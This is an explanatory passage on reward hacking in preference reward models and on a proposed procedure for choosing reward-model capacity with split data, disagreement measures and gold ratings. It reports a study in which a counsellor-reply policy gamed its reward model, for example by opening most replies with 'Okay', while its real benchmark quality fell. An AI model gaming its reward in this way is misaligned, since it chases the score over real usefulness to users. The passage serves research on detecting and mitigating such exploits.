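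Fixing known exploits helps less than one might hope. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies. With the reward model alone, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay", and the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The researchers then added about 15,000 pairs targeting the exploits they had found to the roughly 30,000 original training examples.

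A policy trained with the new reward model still improved and then got worse, mostly through different exploits. The reward model's test accuracy had risen only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The researchers built the new pairs automatically, so this isn't quite a test of fresh human feedback. The preferred response had to avoid every listed exploit and score well under the old reward model, so some of that model's other errors probably carried over.

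Their main method keeps the reward model at full capacity and corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model searches highly scored responses for suspicious patterns and can add a penalty for one of them. With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80.

### A procedure for choosing capacity

A developer can choose capacity by experiment, as with the strength of weight decay. The following procedure combines several published tests, but nobody appears to have tried it in full.

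1. **Fix the representation.** Freeze one strong pretrained language model and reduce its output to a list of features without using the preference labels. Fit heads with, say, 15, 150, 500 and 4,096 weights, and include low-rank updates and full fine-tuning as further options.
2. **Split the comparisons.** Divide them into two halves with no prompts in common. At each capacity, train one reward model on each half, A and B.
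3. **Generate responses.** Have the policy write a large pool of responses to new prompts. For each n, pick the best by A's score.
4. **Measure disagreement.** Put A and B on the same scale, then record how far A's score for the chosen response exceeds B's. Swap the two and average.
5. **Measure gold reward.** Judge the chosen responses by a standard that played no part in training, such as careful human ratings or an answer checker.
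6. **Choose by the peak.** Prefer the capacity whose gold reward reaches the highest peak, and note the n at which it does so.

Disagreement between copies of a reward model can't replace the gold score, though it is easy to measure. In the earlier worked example, two copies of the large, noisy reward model would disagree far more than two copies of the small one, even though the large and small models select almost equally good responses.

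Disagreement is more useful for finding out why the gold score has stopped rising:

| Disagreement as n rises | Gold reward as n rises | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | Flattens or falls | Random error in the fitted weights | Fewer weights, stronger regularisation or more comparisons |
| Stays small | Flattens or falls | An error both copies share, such as a preference for length | Different comparisons or better features |
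| Grows | Keeps rising | Some noise, but real quality still dominates | More comparisons at the same capacity |
| Stays small | Keeps rising | No sign of a problem yet | More weights or a larger n |

These interpretations are inferred from the theory of estimation error. The closest experimental support comes from Coste and colleagues, who used disagreement within an ensemble to penalise responses but not to choose model capacity.

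Other steps have firmer support. Go et al. ran the comparison between disjoint halves, but only for two kinds of reward model. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both tracked gold reward as n rose. Choosing by gold reward instead of accuracy is consistent with *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which found that equally accurate reward models could produce quite different policies. Varying the number of weights on a fixed representation is the least tested step. The closest test is Bravansky et al.'s increase from 5 to 50 features.

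The gold ratings are the main expense. Suppose that, across prompts, the difference in gold rating between the responses chosen at two capacities has a standard deviation of 1. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is then 0.05, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.15 but not one of 0.05. The highest of several noisy peaks also tends to be an overestimate, so the developer should confirm the best capacity's result on new prompts.

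Each copy is trained on only half the data, so the best capacity for the full dataset may be somewhat larger. After retraining on all the data, the developer should check the result with a short reinforcement learning run, using the same gold standard to decide when to stop.
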